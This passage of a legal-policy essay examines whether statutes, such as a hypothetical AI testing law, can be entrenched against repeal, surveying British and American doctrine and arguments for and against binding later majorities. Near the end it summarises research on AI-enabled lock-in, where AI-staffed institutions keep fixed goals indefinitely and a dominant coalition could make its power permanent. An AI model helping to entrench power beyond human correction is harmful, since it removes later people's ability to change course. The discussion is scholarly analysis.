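Ekins argues that an Act cannot limit how later British parliaments change the law. In his view, legislatures in the old empire were created by statute, so a statute could set the conditions on which they acted. The British Parliament's authority comes instead from long acceptance by officials and citizens, so when its members make clear that they are changing the law, they change it, even if they do not follow the procedure in an earlier Act. Ekins also thinks this doctrine is valuable because it lets each parliament decide with the British people what to do. He argues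 that a court that abandoned it would be acting lawlessly.

This account also has a difficulty, because "more than half of those voting" is itself a rule for deciding when the Commons has agreed to a bill. Ekins answers that the members' own understanding of how they act together settles whether they have agreed. That fits the New Zealand Speaker's ruling of 1975, but it also means that a Commons that stops accepting a two-thirds rule is no longer bound by it.

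Hart thought that when a court decides a question this basic, its authority to do so comes from people accepting the answer afterwards. In his words, "all that succeeds is success." A British court that stopped a repeal bill would be testing its authority against a government that had just won an election, perhaps on a promise to repeal the Act.

### Young's "entrenchment effect"

Young asks how much protection a law can get while Parliament keeps its power to repeal it by an ordinary Act. She writes that nobody knows whether a British court would enforce a clause requiring a two-thirds majority, and that no British statute has ever contained a self-entrenched one. Existing referendum requirements bind ministers but not Parliament. She proposes an "entrenchment effect", which makes a principle harder to overturn without giving judges the power to strike down an Act.

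Such limits have some legal effect. Parliament can tell judges how to read later statutes, as it did in section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires them to interpret all legislation, so far as possible, compatibly with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. This reduces the harm to those rights from a carelessly drafted later Act. Judges have also begun to treat certain "constitutional statutes" as immune from implied repeal. Parliament can still override both protections by legislating in clear terms.

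The other part is political. If judges cannot read a statute compatibly with the Convention, they may issue a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force but embarrasses the government. They issued 46 between October 2000 and late 2022. Higher courts overturned ten, five concerned provisions that had already been fixed, and six were still in progress. The government or Parliament dealt with the remaining 25. A minister who introduces a bill must also state on the bill whether it respects Convention rights, and a committee of both houses checks this.

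The record is impressive, but a government that ignores a British declaration may then lose in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Young's other example has no such backstop. The Scotland Act 1998 now states that Westminster "will not normally" legislate on devolved matters without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The Supreme Court declined to enforce those words, and Westminster passed Brexit legislation without the consent of one or more of the devolved legislatures. The same Act declares the Scottish Parliament "permanent", the word Ohio had used for its county seats. Ekins thinks abolishing it without a referendum in Scotland would be lawful but unconstitutional.

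Young concludes that entrenchment is strongest when Parliament creates it, the courts accept it and political pressure backs it up. A principle that only one party supports is therefore a poor candidate for entrenchment.

### What a British AI Act could secure

In December 2026 Britain had no statute like the example AI law. Its AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models, is part of a government department, and no Act of Parliament created it. Ministers can shrink it, give it other work or close it without Parliament's approval.

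Setting up an AI oversight body by Act would protect it more than the long argument about sovereignty might suggest, because British law binds ministers quite strongly even though it does little to bind Parliament. If the Act required the body to test every model above a certain threshold, a minister who told it to stop would be breaking the law, and a court could rule so. A minister who ignored a duty to appoint a head within six months of a vacancy would also be breaking the law. These duties would bind later governments too, until Parliament changed them. Ministers would need to take a bill through both houses to close the body, unless the Act let them amend it by order.

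The Act could also borrow from the Human Rights Act. It could require judges to read later statutes as preserving the duty to test unless the words clearly remove it. This would help if a later product-safety law allowed companies to sell any software with a certain certificate. When a bill would weaken testing, the Act could require ministers to say so on its face, and it could let the testing body report to Parliament when a change would leave some models untested. Such a report would carry less weight than a court's declaration of incompatibility, and would lack the backing of the European Court of Human Rights.

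None of this would stop a government with a Commons majority that openly wanted to end testing. The drafters could add a self-entrenched two-thirds clause, including Loveland's provisions on who may sue and what the court must order, but nobody would know whether it worked until a government defied it. The clause would also let opponents say that the law's supporters did not trust the voters, which is a better argument than they had against testing itself.

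The Act also could not guarantee the body's funding. Parliament can require ministers to fund it properly, but a court cannot order MPs to vote for the money.

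## The American constitutional debate over entrenched statutes

American judges refuse to apply statutes that conflict with the Constitution, so they would have no difficulty holding Congress to a limit it contains. However, no clause of the Constitution states the rule against entrenchment. Doran credits the constitutional lawyer Charles Black with setting out the consensus view, and Black thought the rule "so obvious as rarely to be stated". Congress cannot make an exception for AI testing if the rule follows from the text or structure of the Constitution, but perhaps it can if the rule is only a habit of the courts.

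### What the Supreme Court has said

In 1795 the Georgia legislature sold a huge tract of western land for very little money after land companies bribed many of its members. Voters replaced them, and in 1796 a new legislature cancelled the sale. By then, buyers who had nothing to do with the bribery owned some of the land. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Georgia could not take it back. He accepted that one legislature cannot reduce the powers of a later one, a principle that for general legislation "can never be controverted". But he reasoned that a sale is an act done under a law, and repealing the law does not undo the sale. By the same reasoning, repealing the example AI law would end the duty to test from that day on, but the government could not reclaim money it had already paid to outside testers.

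Marshall had relied on the principle before. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which established that federal courts can refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes, he reasoned that a constitution must be either a higher law that ordinary means cannot change or an act like any other, which the legislature can alter whenever it likes. He did not consider a statute that the legislature could not alter.

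In *Manigault v. Springs* (1905), a landowner challenged a South Carolina act that allowed a dam across a creek. An earlier statute required people who wanted a special act for their own benefit to give public notice first, and the landowner argued that the dam act was void because nobody had done so. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the notice requirement was only a statute, which the legislature could repeal, amend or disregard. This is discouraging for an American drafter who hopes to copy the New South Wales referendum clause. But the Court read the notice law as guidance for petitioners, so it did not have to deal with a statute expressly meant to control later legislators.

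Congress "perpetually dedicated" Rock Creek Park in Washington to the public, but a later Congress told the city's commissioners to build a fire engine house there. Owners of neighbouring land claimed a right to keep the park as it was. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, saying that the will of one Congress "does not impose itself upon those to follow in succeeding years". Posner and Vermeule think the Court avoided the entrenchment question by a strained reading of the statute. Doran says that no later majority in Congress has tested the dedication, but the Act ordering the fire engine house looks very much like a test.

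The longest modern discussion of the rule that one legislature cannot bind its successors is in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a dispute over promises that federal regulators had made to savings institutions. Justice David Souter traced the rule to Blackstone and observed that it had always been in some tension with the American Constitution, which lets a legislature limit its successors in some ways, for instance by making contracts. His opinion lacked majority support, and the Court decided the case on other grounds. The Court repeated the rule in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), a case about drug sentences.

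In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, Eule listed the Supreme Court's statements on entrenchment up to 1987, including *Newton*, *Reichelderfer* and a 1948 footnote, and complained that "no real analysis" accompanied them. His complaint seems fair. None of the cases described here involved a statute that required a two-thirds vote for its repeal, so the statements are all somewhat broader than the decisions needed. Lower courts would almost certainly follow them anyway.

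### The power to make laws

Posner and Vermeule put the burden of proof on opponents of entrenchment, arguing that Congress may entrench a statute unless something in the Constitution forbids it. The Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, such as commerce among the states, and lets it pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. Since 1819, the Supreme Court has read "necessary" to mean little more than useful. Suppose Congress may regulate AI models as part of interstate commerce, and firms would invest more in safety testing if they knew the duty to test would last. A clause protecting that duty from repeal would then be useful for regulating commerce, which would bring it within the "necessary and proper" power.

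Doran objects that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, so silence cannot give it a power to entrench. This is a good answer to an argument from silence alone, but Posner and Vermeule also rely on the necessary-and-proper power, which Doran does not address. Their argument is more vulnerable in its reading of "proper", which they take to refer only to limits found elsewhere. Anyone who thinks it improper for one Congress to bind the next will read the word more broadly, and the two sides will be back to disputing whether entrenchment is allowed.

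In 1995, the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that Congress cannot bind its successors because the opening words of Article I of the Constitution give it only "legislative Powers", which lawyers traditionally understood not to include binding a later legislature. Posner and Vermeule reply that the phrase describes the kind of power Congress has, not how successive Congresses share it. They also point out that Article I expressly bans several things that English lawyers already thought a legislature should not do, such as passing ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were lawful when people did them. The drafters would not have needed to write these bans, they argue, if "legislative Powers" already included the traditional limits.

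Their other example is Blackstone's rule that repealing a repealing act revives the original act. Blackstone lists it alongside the rule against binding later parliaments. Congress has abolished the revival rule by statute, and American lawyers have not treated it as part of the Constitution.

I find the argument from the listed bans less convincing than it first appears. A written ban on ex post facto laws made sense because the people it protects cannot protect themselves against a legislature. The rule against entrenchment protects a later majority in Congress, which can protect itself by passing a repeal, so the drafters may have thought the rule needed no clause.

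### What the founders assumed

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) answer Posner and Vermeule with what they call the first comprehensive defence of the view that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenched statutes. They argue that the framers adopted the existing Anglo-American practice, and they cite early comments by James Madison that were new to the debate.

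Posner and Vermeule wrote that endorsements of the rule against entrenchment from the founding period were "remarkably hard to find", and they claimed that Madison supported their view. In a February 1790 letter to Thomas Jefferson, Madison divided political acts into constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He described the second group, which resembles entrenched statutes, as laws containing stipulations, and he went on to discuss the public debt. He seems to have meant promises to outsiders, like Georgia's land sale, and a duty to test AI models is not a promise of that kind.

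*The Federalist* No. 53, an essay written to win support for the Constitution and usually credited to Madison, is more direct. It contrasts a constitution, which the people establish and the government cannot alter, with "a law established by the government and alterable by the government". It cites Britain's Septennial Act of 1716 as an example of what happens without that distinction. In 1694 Parliament had limited its own term to three years, and the 1716 Act extended it to seven, including for the members then sitting.

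Alexander Hamilton's view is less clear. In Federalist No. 78 he called the last-in-time rule a "mere rule of construction", from which Posner and Vermeule infer that it applies only when the earlier statute does not specify which should prevail. But Hamilton also derived the rule from "the nature and reason of the thing", which suggests it is more than a default that Congress could override. On balance the founding evidence favours Rappaport and McGinnis, although most of it is passing remarks.

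A defender of the rule against entrenchment could also rely on long practice, whatever the founders thought. Posner and Vermeule doubt that the practice is so uniform. Dicey treated the entrenching clauses in the British Acts of Union as failures, but those for Scotland had lasted 146 years and those for Ireland 69, longer than many constitutions. Posner and Vermeule count these clauses as successes and as part of what the founders knew. The Irish Act dates from 1800, however, so it cannot have influenced a constitution drafted in 1787.

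Congress has occasionally written statutes as though they might restrain it. The tariff compromise of 1833 provided for lowering import duties in stages until 1842, and its last section said that nothing in the Act should prevent Congress from passing certain later laws, such as laws against evading the duties. Congress raised the duties in 1842. *Aldridge v. Williams*, an 1845 case about the duties under the 1833 Act, records the view that Congress could not possibly have doubted its power to change them.

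Posner and Vermeule add that there is "a self-defeating air" about the argument from practice, because it binds the present to the habits of past legislatures in order to prove that past legislatures cannot bind the present. This objection applies to anyone who relies on practice alone, but not to Rappaport and McGinnis, who use practice as evidence of what the Constitution meant when the states ratified it.

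### Equal Congresses and sunset clauses

Blackstone and Justice Swayne both based the rule against entrenchment on the equality of successive legislatures. Posner and Vermeule answer that Congresses would also be equal if each could bind its successors, since all would have the same power to entrench. Earlier Congresses would have more influence in practice, but they already do, because they choose policies first and later Congresses find those policies awkward to change. The nineteenth-century jurist Thomas Cooley feared that legislatures would remove one subject after another until their successors had none left. Posner and Vermeule reply that new subjects keep appearing. AI is an example, since no Congress of the 1950s could have entrenched a policy on testing language models.

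Eule tied the rule against entrenchment to elections. House members serve two years and senators six, and he took these terms to limit how far a Congress can commit the people it represents. Posner and Vermeule call this "baffling" as a reading of the text, which sets how long members serve, not how long statutes last. If it also limited statutes, they argue, every ordinary law should lapse at the end of the Congress that passed it.

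Congress sometimes gives a statute a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless Congress renews it. Everyone agrees that such clauses are valid. Posner and Vermeule call the sunset clause the mirror image of an entrenching clause, since an entrenching clause stops a later Congress from repealing a law, while a sunset clause stops it from keeping a law by doing nothing. They ask why the equal authority of successive Congresses would rule out entrenching clauses but allow sunset clauses.

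Suppose the example AI law has a sunset clause and expires in 2032. Congress must then pass it again for testing to continue, which it can do if majorities in both houses and the president want to keep the law. If the law instead has no expiry date and an entrenching clause forbids its repeal, the same majorities and president cannot end testing even if they want to, because a vote to repeal would have no effect.

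Posner and Vermeule foresee this answer and say it assumes the point in dispute, that a later Congress is entitled to get its way by passing a law. But the assumption has some basis in the text. Article I sets out how a bill becomes law, and it does not guarantee that an old law will continue if Congress does nothing. Posner and Vermeule respond that proper passage is not always enough, since an Act restricting free speech can go through every step and still have no force. But the Constitution defeats that Act, whereas an entrenching clause is only a statute of the same rank as the Act it would have to defeat. The two sides disagree about whether a statute can do that, and the comparison with sunset clauses does not help settle the question.

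The comparison works better as a point about politics. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 senators voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the bill containing the extension failed, and the ban ended that September. Because a federal law needs the approval of both houses and, normally, the president, those who favor the default outcome have a large advantage. The 1994 Congress had made expiration the default, and a Senate majority ten years later could not change it.

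### Amendment by ordinary statute

Article V of the Constitution lets two thirds of each house of Congress propose an amendment, or two thirds of the states call a convention to do so, and requires three quarters of the states to ratify it. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes an argument that McGinnis and Rappaport based on this procedure in 1995. If the Senate adopted a rule against tax increases that its successors could not change, the rule "would function exactly as if it were a constitutional prohibition on tax increases". The Constitution allows such prohibitions only through Article V, so a legislature cannot create one by itself.

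The voting thresholds support the critics of entrenchment. If every member votes, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass an AI oversight law with the president's signature. If that law effectively banned its own repeal, opponents would need a constitutional amendment to end it, which 38 of the 50 states must ratify. Thirteen states could then preserve a law that had never had more than a bare majority in Congress.

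Posner and Vermeule deny that an entrenched statute is equivalent to an amendment because it cannot give the federal government new powers or take away constitutional rights. They see it as a third kind of law, between statutes and the Constitution, and say that Article V does not cover it. But an entrenched statute can still restrict what Congress may do, just as an amendment can, and that is the purpose of the entrenching clause.

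They think the argument from Article V is really about whether anything short of a constitutional rule can bind a later Congress. They say it can, and that nothing in the Constitution indicates otherwise. *Marbury* is some evidence against them, since Marshall's reasoning there recognizes only two kinds of law, the Constitution and ordinary statutes. A third kind, the entrenched statute, is possible, however. Eule notes that in 1969 Israel's Supreme Court invalidated legislation that the Knesset had passed without following a procedure entrenched by an earlier Knesset. But Israel had no complete written constitution, and so no equivalent of Article V for an entrenched law to bypass.

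Posner and Vermeule also rely on Article V, which entrenches some of the Constitution's own provisions. It protected two of them from amendment until 1808, and it still protects each state's equal vote in the Senate. If the framers could bind later framers, they argue, a legislature should be able to bind later legislatures, especially since an amendment can still undo an entrenched statute. Doran answers that Article V shows the framers considered entrenchment and allowed it in particular cases, but is not evidence about statutes. If anything, because the framers protected three specific provisions and gave Congress no similar express power, they probably did not mean to imply one.

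McGinnis and Rappaport would let a chamber of Congress require a supermajority for some decisions, provided a simple majority can repeal the requirement. Point of Order argues that this proviso is hard to apply. If the majority can demand a vote on the requirement whenever it likes, the requirement has little effect, and if it cannot, a chamber could protect a rule forever by never allowing a vote on it. The proviso still gives a clear answer for the example AI law, whose two-thirds clause would be valid if 51 senators and 218 representatives could remove it and void otherwise.

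### Each chamber's control of its rules

Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, rely on a different clause, which allows each house of Congress to "determine the Rules of its Proceedings". According to Doran, they call it "the best constitutional basis" for the rule against entrenchment. They imagine a Congress One and a Congress Two, each with full authority over how it passes laws. If Congress One could require a two-thirds majority in Congress Two, it would take away part of Congress Two's authority.

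Doran thinks this argument is circular. If Congress One cannot bind Congress Two, then Congress One's own authority is incomplete, because its rules stop at the next election. One Congress's authority must be limited, and the clause does not specify which. Posner and Vermeule likewise read "each House" as dividing labour between the House and the Senate. Chemerinsky and Catherine Fisk had taken a similar view in an earlier article, writing that the clause "is silent as to timing".

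Roberts and Chemerinsky also cite *United States v. Ballin* (1892), where the Supreme Court described the rulemaking power as "a continuous power, always subject to be exercised by the house". Doran replies that a power that is not exhausted by use could still be used to bind a successor. This is logically correct, but "always subject to be exercised" more naturally describes a power that a later House holds in full. *Ballin* was about whether the House had a quorum, so the phrase is weak evidence either way.

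Even if Roberts and Chemerinsky are right, the clause they rely on concerns only proceedings. It bears on a requirement of 67 votes for repeal, but not on a flat statement that nobody may ever repeal the Act, because such a statement regulates no proceeding. One of the other arguments would have to succeed to defeat it.

### Entrenchment under matching rules

Rappaport and McGinnis think entrenchment can sometimes be good, although they hold that Congress cannot do it by statute. They presume that an entrenched law is desirable only if legislators passed it under the same supermajority rule required to repeal it, which they call symmetric entrenchment. They argue that a law that needs two thirds of the votes is likely to be better than one that needs only a simple majority, and that this makes up for the added danger of making it hard to repeal. Asymmetric entrenchment lacks this assurance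 and lets a majority protect its current preferences from later repeal.

Posner and Vermeule's ban on bicycles in the park is a clear example of asymmetry, because 51 members passed it but repealing it would take 66. The New South Wales referendum clause is another. Loveland's imaginary judges refused to compare such different requirements, but a court can easily check whether two vote thresholds are the same.

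The theory offers less guidance on a law that is popular from the start. Suppose 80 of 100 senators voted for an AI testing law that needed only 51 votes. The support was wide, but the law could have passed with fewer than 67 votes. On Rappaport and McGinnis's wording, asymmetry depends on the number of votes required, so entrenching this law would still count as asymmetric.

Sterk is less willing to accept a compromise. He worries that a legislature could use entrenchment to burden later generations or reward interest groups, and wants later legislatures to keep some way to adjust the law.

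More recent work has moved away from whether an entrenching clause is valid. Doran doubts that any federal statute has ever bound a later Congress, and compares the debate to a parlour game. He would rather study the ordinary features of Congress that make laws hard to change, such as its committees. Levinson and Sachs ask why public law condemns formal entrenchment but ignores or excuses the practical kind. Vermeule himself, in *Adrian Vermeule Reviews "A Republic of Statutes"*, says that even a landmark like the Voting Rights Act has no formal protection, and that Congress could repeal it with the same majorities it needed to pass it.

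### "This Act may not be repealed"

Suppose Congress writes those words into the example AI law. Four years later, a new Congress repeals it by 220 votes to 215 in the House and 52 to 48 in the Senate, the president signs the repeal, and the testing body closes. Supporters of testing would struggle even to get into court, because federal judges hear only cases brought by people who can show a concrete injury of their own. A general fear of unsafe AI would probably not count.

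The dispute could arise more directly if an official, trusting the original Act, tried to fine a developer for releasing an untested model. The developer would rely on the repeal, and the judge would have to decide which statute applied. Doran's point that Congress judges its own procedure would not remove that question, because the clause does not concern procedure. The judge would almost certainly apply the later Act, citing *Reichelderfer*, *Winstar* and *Dorsey*. To win, the official would have to persuade the Supreme Court to abandon a principle it has stated since 1803 in order to enforce a law that an elected Congress and president had just repealed.

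A clause requiring a two-thirds vote of each house for repeal would face another obstacle, because federal courts since *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892) have treated the signatures of both houses' presiding officers on a bill as conclusive proof that Congress passed it. If the Speaker and the president of the Senate signed a repeal that had won only 52 Senate votes, a court would have both this rule and *Manigault* as reasons to let it stand.

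The invalid clause would probably do no harm to the rest of the Act. Posner and Vermeule separate the validity of an entrenching clause from that of the law it protects, so a developer could not use the clause's invalidity as an excuse for refusing to submit a model for testing. The clause might also have some political value, since opponents would have to explain why they were breaking an express promise. Experience with the Budget Control Act of 2011 suggests that this value would be small. That Act capped spending for ten years and imposed automatic cuts if the caps were exceeded, but did not try to stop later Congresses from changing them. Doran records that Congress relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

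The entrenchment clause could lose the bill votes from members who supported testing but did not want to bind their successors. A sponsor who had to bargain would do better to give up that clause and resist a sunset clause. Opponents would normally have to win both houses and the presidency to repeal a law with no expiry date, but a majority in either house could end an expiring law by declining to hold a vote on renewal.

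## Arguments for and against binding later majorities

An American court would almost certainly refuse to enforce a clause in the example AI law that barred Congress from repealing the law. It would enforce the same clause in a constitutional amendment, and a majority that wanted to end testing in 2045 would be bound by it. Whether today's voters can fairly bind later ones is a separate question from whether the law allows it.

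### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that one generation may not bind the next. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it during their lives but do not own it outright. He reasoned that a man's claim to his land ends when he dies, so he has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so a generation has no natural right to make the next one pay its debts either.

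Jefferson then used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables to calculate how long a generation lasts. He found that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded to nineteen years. By then most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone, so he concluded that every law and constitution expires after nineteen years and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right."

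On this view, even an ordinary AI testing law passed in 2027 would lapse in 2046. One reply is that the living can repeal any law they dislike. Jefferson answered that a power of repeal is not as good as an expiry date, because factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them and members pursue their own interests. He expected these influences to keep bad laws in force. Some supporters of AI oversight expect the same influences to get a good law repealed, so they want to make repeal harder.

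Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so an approaching expiry date would set off violent struggles over renewal and lower the value of property in the meantime. The obstacles that made repeal unreliable would make renewal unreliable too. He also doubted that the living owe the dead nothing. People inherit land their predecessors improved and may inherit debt from repelling an invasion, and he thought those who benefit should bear a fair share of the cost.

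Madison defended old laws by appealing to tacit assent, the idea that people can be taken to accept a law if nobody objects to it. This reasoning supports ordinary statutes but counts against entrenched ones. If 55 of 100 senators vote to end AI testing and entrenchment keeps the duty to test in force, its survival doesn't show that the Senate accepts it. Madison also said that majority rule is itself a convention, and that a society's constitution could require a larger share of the votes. That supports a supermajority rule that a society has adopted for itself more than one that 51 senators wrote for their successors.

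In *Rights of Man* (1791), Paine attacked Edmund Burke's argument that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation to its royal line for ever. Paine accepted that its members could act for the people who had chosen them, but denied that they could act for people not yet born. He called "governing beyond the grave" a ridiculous and insolent tyranny. He also pointed out that no parliament can keep even a single person under a parent's control past the age of twenty-one.

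The objection that entrenchment binds people who had no say in it largely does not apply to a clause with a time limit. Entrenchment ranges by degrees from provisional to permanent, as Albert (2017) points out in *Constitutional Handcuffs*. A two-thirds rule that lapsed after ten years would mostly bind the same adults whose representatives passed it.

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, objected to irrevocable laws because legislators can learn about the needs of their own time but can only guess at those of the next century. Such a law takes a decision away from people who have the facts and gives it to people who could not have had them. He thought living under such a law was worse than living under a despot, who might change his mind. He also suspected that people appeal to a law's permanence only when the law is bad, since the defenders of a good one can point to its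 merits. That suspicion assumes that legislators listen to reasons, and Jefferson's remarks on bribery are a fair answer to it.

### Elections, boards and gravel paths

More recent critics base their objection on elections, and it applies even to a clause that lasts for only one term. *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that voting would become "an exercise in futility" if earlier voters' policy choices bound new representatives. Eule tied the rule against entrenchment to the electoral cycle and based it on agency theory, in which members of Congress act for the people as an agent acts for a client.

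Posner and Vermeule test this theory against company law. Directors are agents of the shareholders, yet they can sign a contract that binds the company long after they leave. Eule's explanation was that shareholders want directors to have this power, whereas voters do not want Congress to have it. Posner and Vermeule see no evidence for the claim about voters. They admit that later shareholders choose to buy in, at a price that reflects the company's contracts, while people do not choose the statutes they are born under. They dismiss this difference because ordinary statutes also affect people who never consented. But those people can repeal an ordinary statute when they grow up, so the difference matters more than Posner and Vermeule allow.

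The law professor Michael Klarman accepted laws that govern the present and unavoidably affect the future. He objected when a majority seeks more control over the future than it needs to govern the present, because he held that present majorities should rule themselves.

Posner and Vermeule answer with another example about the park. Suppose the legislature replaces the smooth concrete paths with gravel, purely to keep bicycles out. A later majority that wants bicycles back would have to pay for new concrete and might decide it cannot afford it. The gravel would obstruct that majority as effectively as a two-thirds clause, yet nobody thinks a legislature lacks the power to lay gravel.

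The example shows that every law leaves later majorities with fewer or more expensive options, but it does not remove Klarman's distinction. A later majority that wants bicycles badly enough can pay for the labour and materials that new concrete requires. Under a two-thirds clause, a majority short of two-thirds cannot repeal the law however much it is willing to pay, even though repeal would cost the public nothing.

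A rule against entrenching clauses also leaves other methods of entrenchment available. Levinson and Sachs describe how Republican officeholders sought to protect their hold on power by passing restrictive labour laws for public employees, whose unions mobilise voters for Democrats. Those laws have no clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal, but they may affect later elections more than such a clause would.

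### Why a majority might tie its successors' hands

The best argument for binding later majorities is that some people will act only if they trust that a promise will be kept. Lenders may accept a lower interest rate from a government whose successors cannot easily repudiate the debt. Posner and Vermeule extend the point to promises that politicians make to one another. Members of Congress may all agree that the country has too many military bases, but also know that each of them will fight to save the local one. All of them do better if they commit in advance to accepting a commission's list of closures.

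AI testing depends on this kind of trust in at least one way. The testing body needs engineers who could earn many times a government salary at private companies, and those who give up the higher pay would like to know that their public jobs will exist in five years.

Posner and Vermeule also argue that entrenchment can leave later majorities better off, because a government that cannot bind its successors by law may do so by more expensive means. To convince an enemy of its resolve, it might station troops abroad, knowing that later governments will find it politically hard to withdraw them. A later majority might prefer to inherit a military budget that can be cut only by a two-thirds vote. Posner and Vermeule concede that interest groups would pay more for an entrenched favour than for an ordinary one, but point out that these groups would then stop paying every year to defend it.

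Some defenders of entrenchment answer the fear of a disastrous entrenched law by pointing out that legislatures can already do disastrous things. A majority could sell the public lands for very little or abolish the army, and nobody proposes to take those powers away. But a country that has abolished its army can start to rebuild it as soon as a majority wants to, whereas entrenchment could prevent a later majority from repealing a disastrous law.

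A binding rule also makes the law predictable, and private bodies value this as much as governments do. *Constitutional Collapse* (2017) lists churches, companies and homeowners' associations among the bodies whose governing documents are hard to amend, and describes the tradeoff as stability gained "at the price of dynamism." But the rule provides this stability only if it holds when a later majority wants to break it. Levinson (2011) treats this as a general problem for constitutions and tries to identify the political mechanisms that make commitments last.

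### When changing the law is expensive

Gilbert argues in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019) that majority rule can make a society worse off even when voters are rational and no minority feels intensely about the issue. This can happen because of transition costs, the expense of adjusting to a new law.

A majority can gain from a change in the law that costs voters as a whole more than it is worth. Suppose that a change is worth $10 to each of 51 voters and nothing to the other 49, and that all 100 must spend $6 adjusting to it. The 51 each come out $4 ahead and vote for the change, but together the voters have spent $600 to gain $510. If the majority later shifts, they may spend another $600 reversing the change.

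If a change would give 51 voters a total of $204 and cost the other 49 voters $294, the 49 could pay the 51 to drop it. Gilbert thinks entrenchment is unnecessary where people can easily strike such bargains, and a second-best solution where they cannot. Millions of voters cannot easily bargain this way, but a two-thirds rule would block the change because only 51 of the 100 voters support it.

The strength of the argument depends on the kind of cost. Gilbert finds that variable costs, which grow with the size of the change, make the case for entrenchment stronger than scholars had realised. Fixed costs, which are the same however small the change is, weaken it. If any amendment costs industry $1 billion in new procedures, it is better to wait until the law is badly out of date and then rewrite it than to make small corrections. But entrenchment encourages only minor changes, because a proposal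 has to satisfy members who want little change. The country then gets either no reform or one too small to justify the $1 billion.

### Firms that grow and rules that age

The case for acting early on AI rests on the prediction that AI companies will gain political power over time. If they do, a majority that repeals AI testing requirements in 2035 may be acting on the companies' wishes more than the voters', and a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would protect voters from that majority.

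The same worry can count against entrenching an early law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they are well organised and the public is not. A testing law drafted with their help might suit them and burden smaller rivals, and a two-thirds clause would then protect the companies.

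Opponents of regulation could use an entrenchment clause as well. In June 2025 a budget bill in Congress contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that the ban would have been hard to reverse even as an ordinary statute, because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 bills became law in 2023). If Congress could entrench laws, a majority that favored the ban could have made it even harder to reverse.

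The other worry is that early rules will be wrong. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) compare passing durable, technology-specific AI statutes to pouring wet cement during an earthquake. They cite a California furniture flammability standard that in effect became national and filled homes with flame retardants that may be toxic.

Thresholds in AI legislation can cover too many models or too few. Dickinson and Frazier expect rules triggered by the amount of computing used in training to cover many more models than legislators intended. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base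 model. The $100 million threshold would have been obsolete within a year, and changing it would have taken a new bill.

Winter and Bullock, of the research organisation Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), want governments to avoid rigid rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later, by recruiting experts, testing models and requiring companies to report. They argue that nobody can predict what rules AI will require, and that an agency takes years to build. Dickinson and Frazier are more sceptical of legislation and prefer ordinary liability law, with temporary statutes to fill gaps. They recommend that legislators who must act include expiry dates, compulsory reviews and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the agency is competent to enforce it.

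Waiting also requires trust, because people who favour regulation may doubt that the other side will ever agree to it. LawAI (2026) proposes a bargain in which the legislature passes a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do the work of compliance cheaply. Under one sample clause, on exports of risky models, the Secretary of Commerce must first find that an automated checker exists with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of at most $10,000 per model. LawAI acknowledges that a hostile administration could delay the finding. A later majority could also repeal the rule before it took effect, so the bargain depends on protection against repeal.

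### Institutions that do not drift

Bentham thought dead legislators had no physical means of constraining the living, and could do so only if the living accepted a bad argument. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman question that assumption in a 2022 essay on lock-in, by which they mean a state of affairs that becomes almost impossible to change. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work people do, would make it technically feasible to run an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years.

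Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want different things or read the founding texts differently. An AI system's goals are stored as digital information, which can be copied to many places and checked for errors. If a dispute arose over what the founders meant, an institution could consult an unaltered copy of the original system. Its staff would be unlikely to rebel if they were AI systems that shared its aims. The remaining danger is an outside force strong enough to destroy the institution, and a coalition holding most of the world's economic and military power would not face one.

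The argument depends on engineers being able to build AI systems that reliably keep the goals they are given, which current methods do not ensure. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it.

If a company or government could one day make its position permanent, a repeal of AI oversight shortly before then might never be undone. Bad oversight could become permanent in the same way, for example if a government used the testing body's expertise to keep itself in power. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because of that danger. They think the ability to test models well gives a government much less scope for abuse than those powers would.

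### A break-even sum

Whether to entrench a rule depends on how often entrenchment would save a good rule and how often it would preserve a bad one. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal matters only when a smaller majority wants repeal. If 80 senators think a rule has become absurd, they can repeal it despite the clause.

Let *p* be the chance that the rule is still sound in ten years. If it is sound, let *c* be the chance that a majority short of two thirds would repeal it. If it has gone bad, let *d* be the chance that such a majority would. *G* is the loss from repealing a sound rule and *B* the loss from keeping a bad one. Entrenching is worthwhile only if

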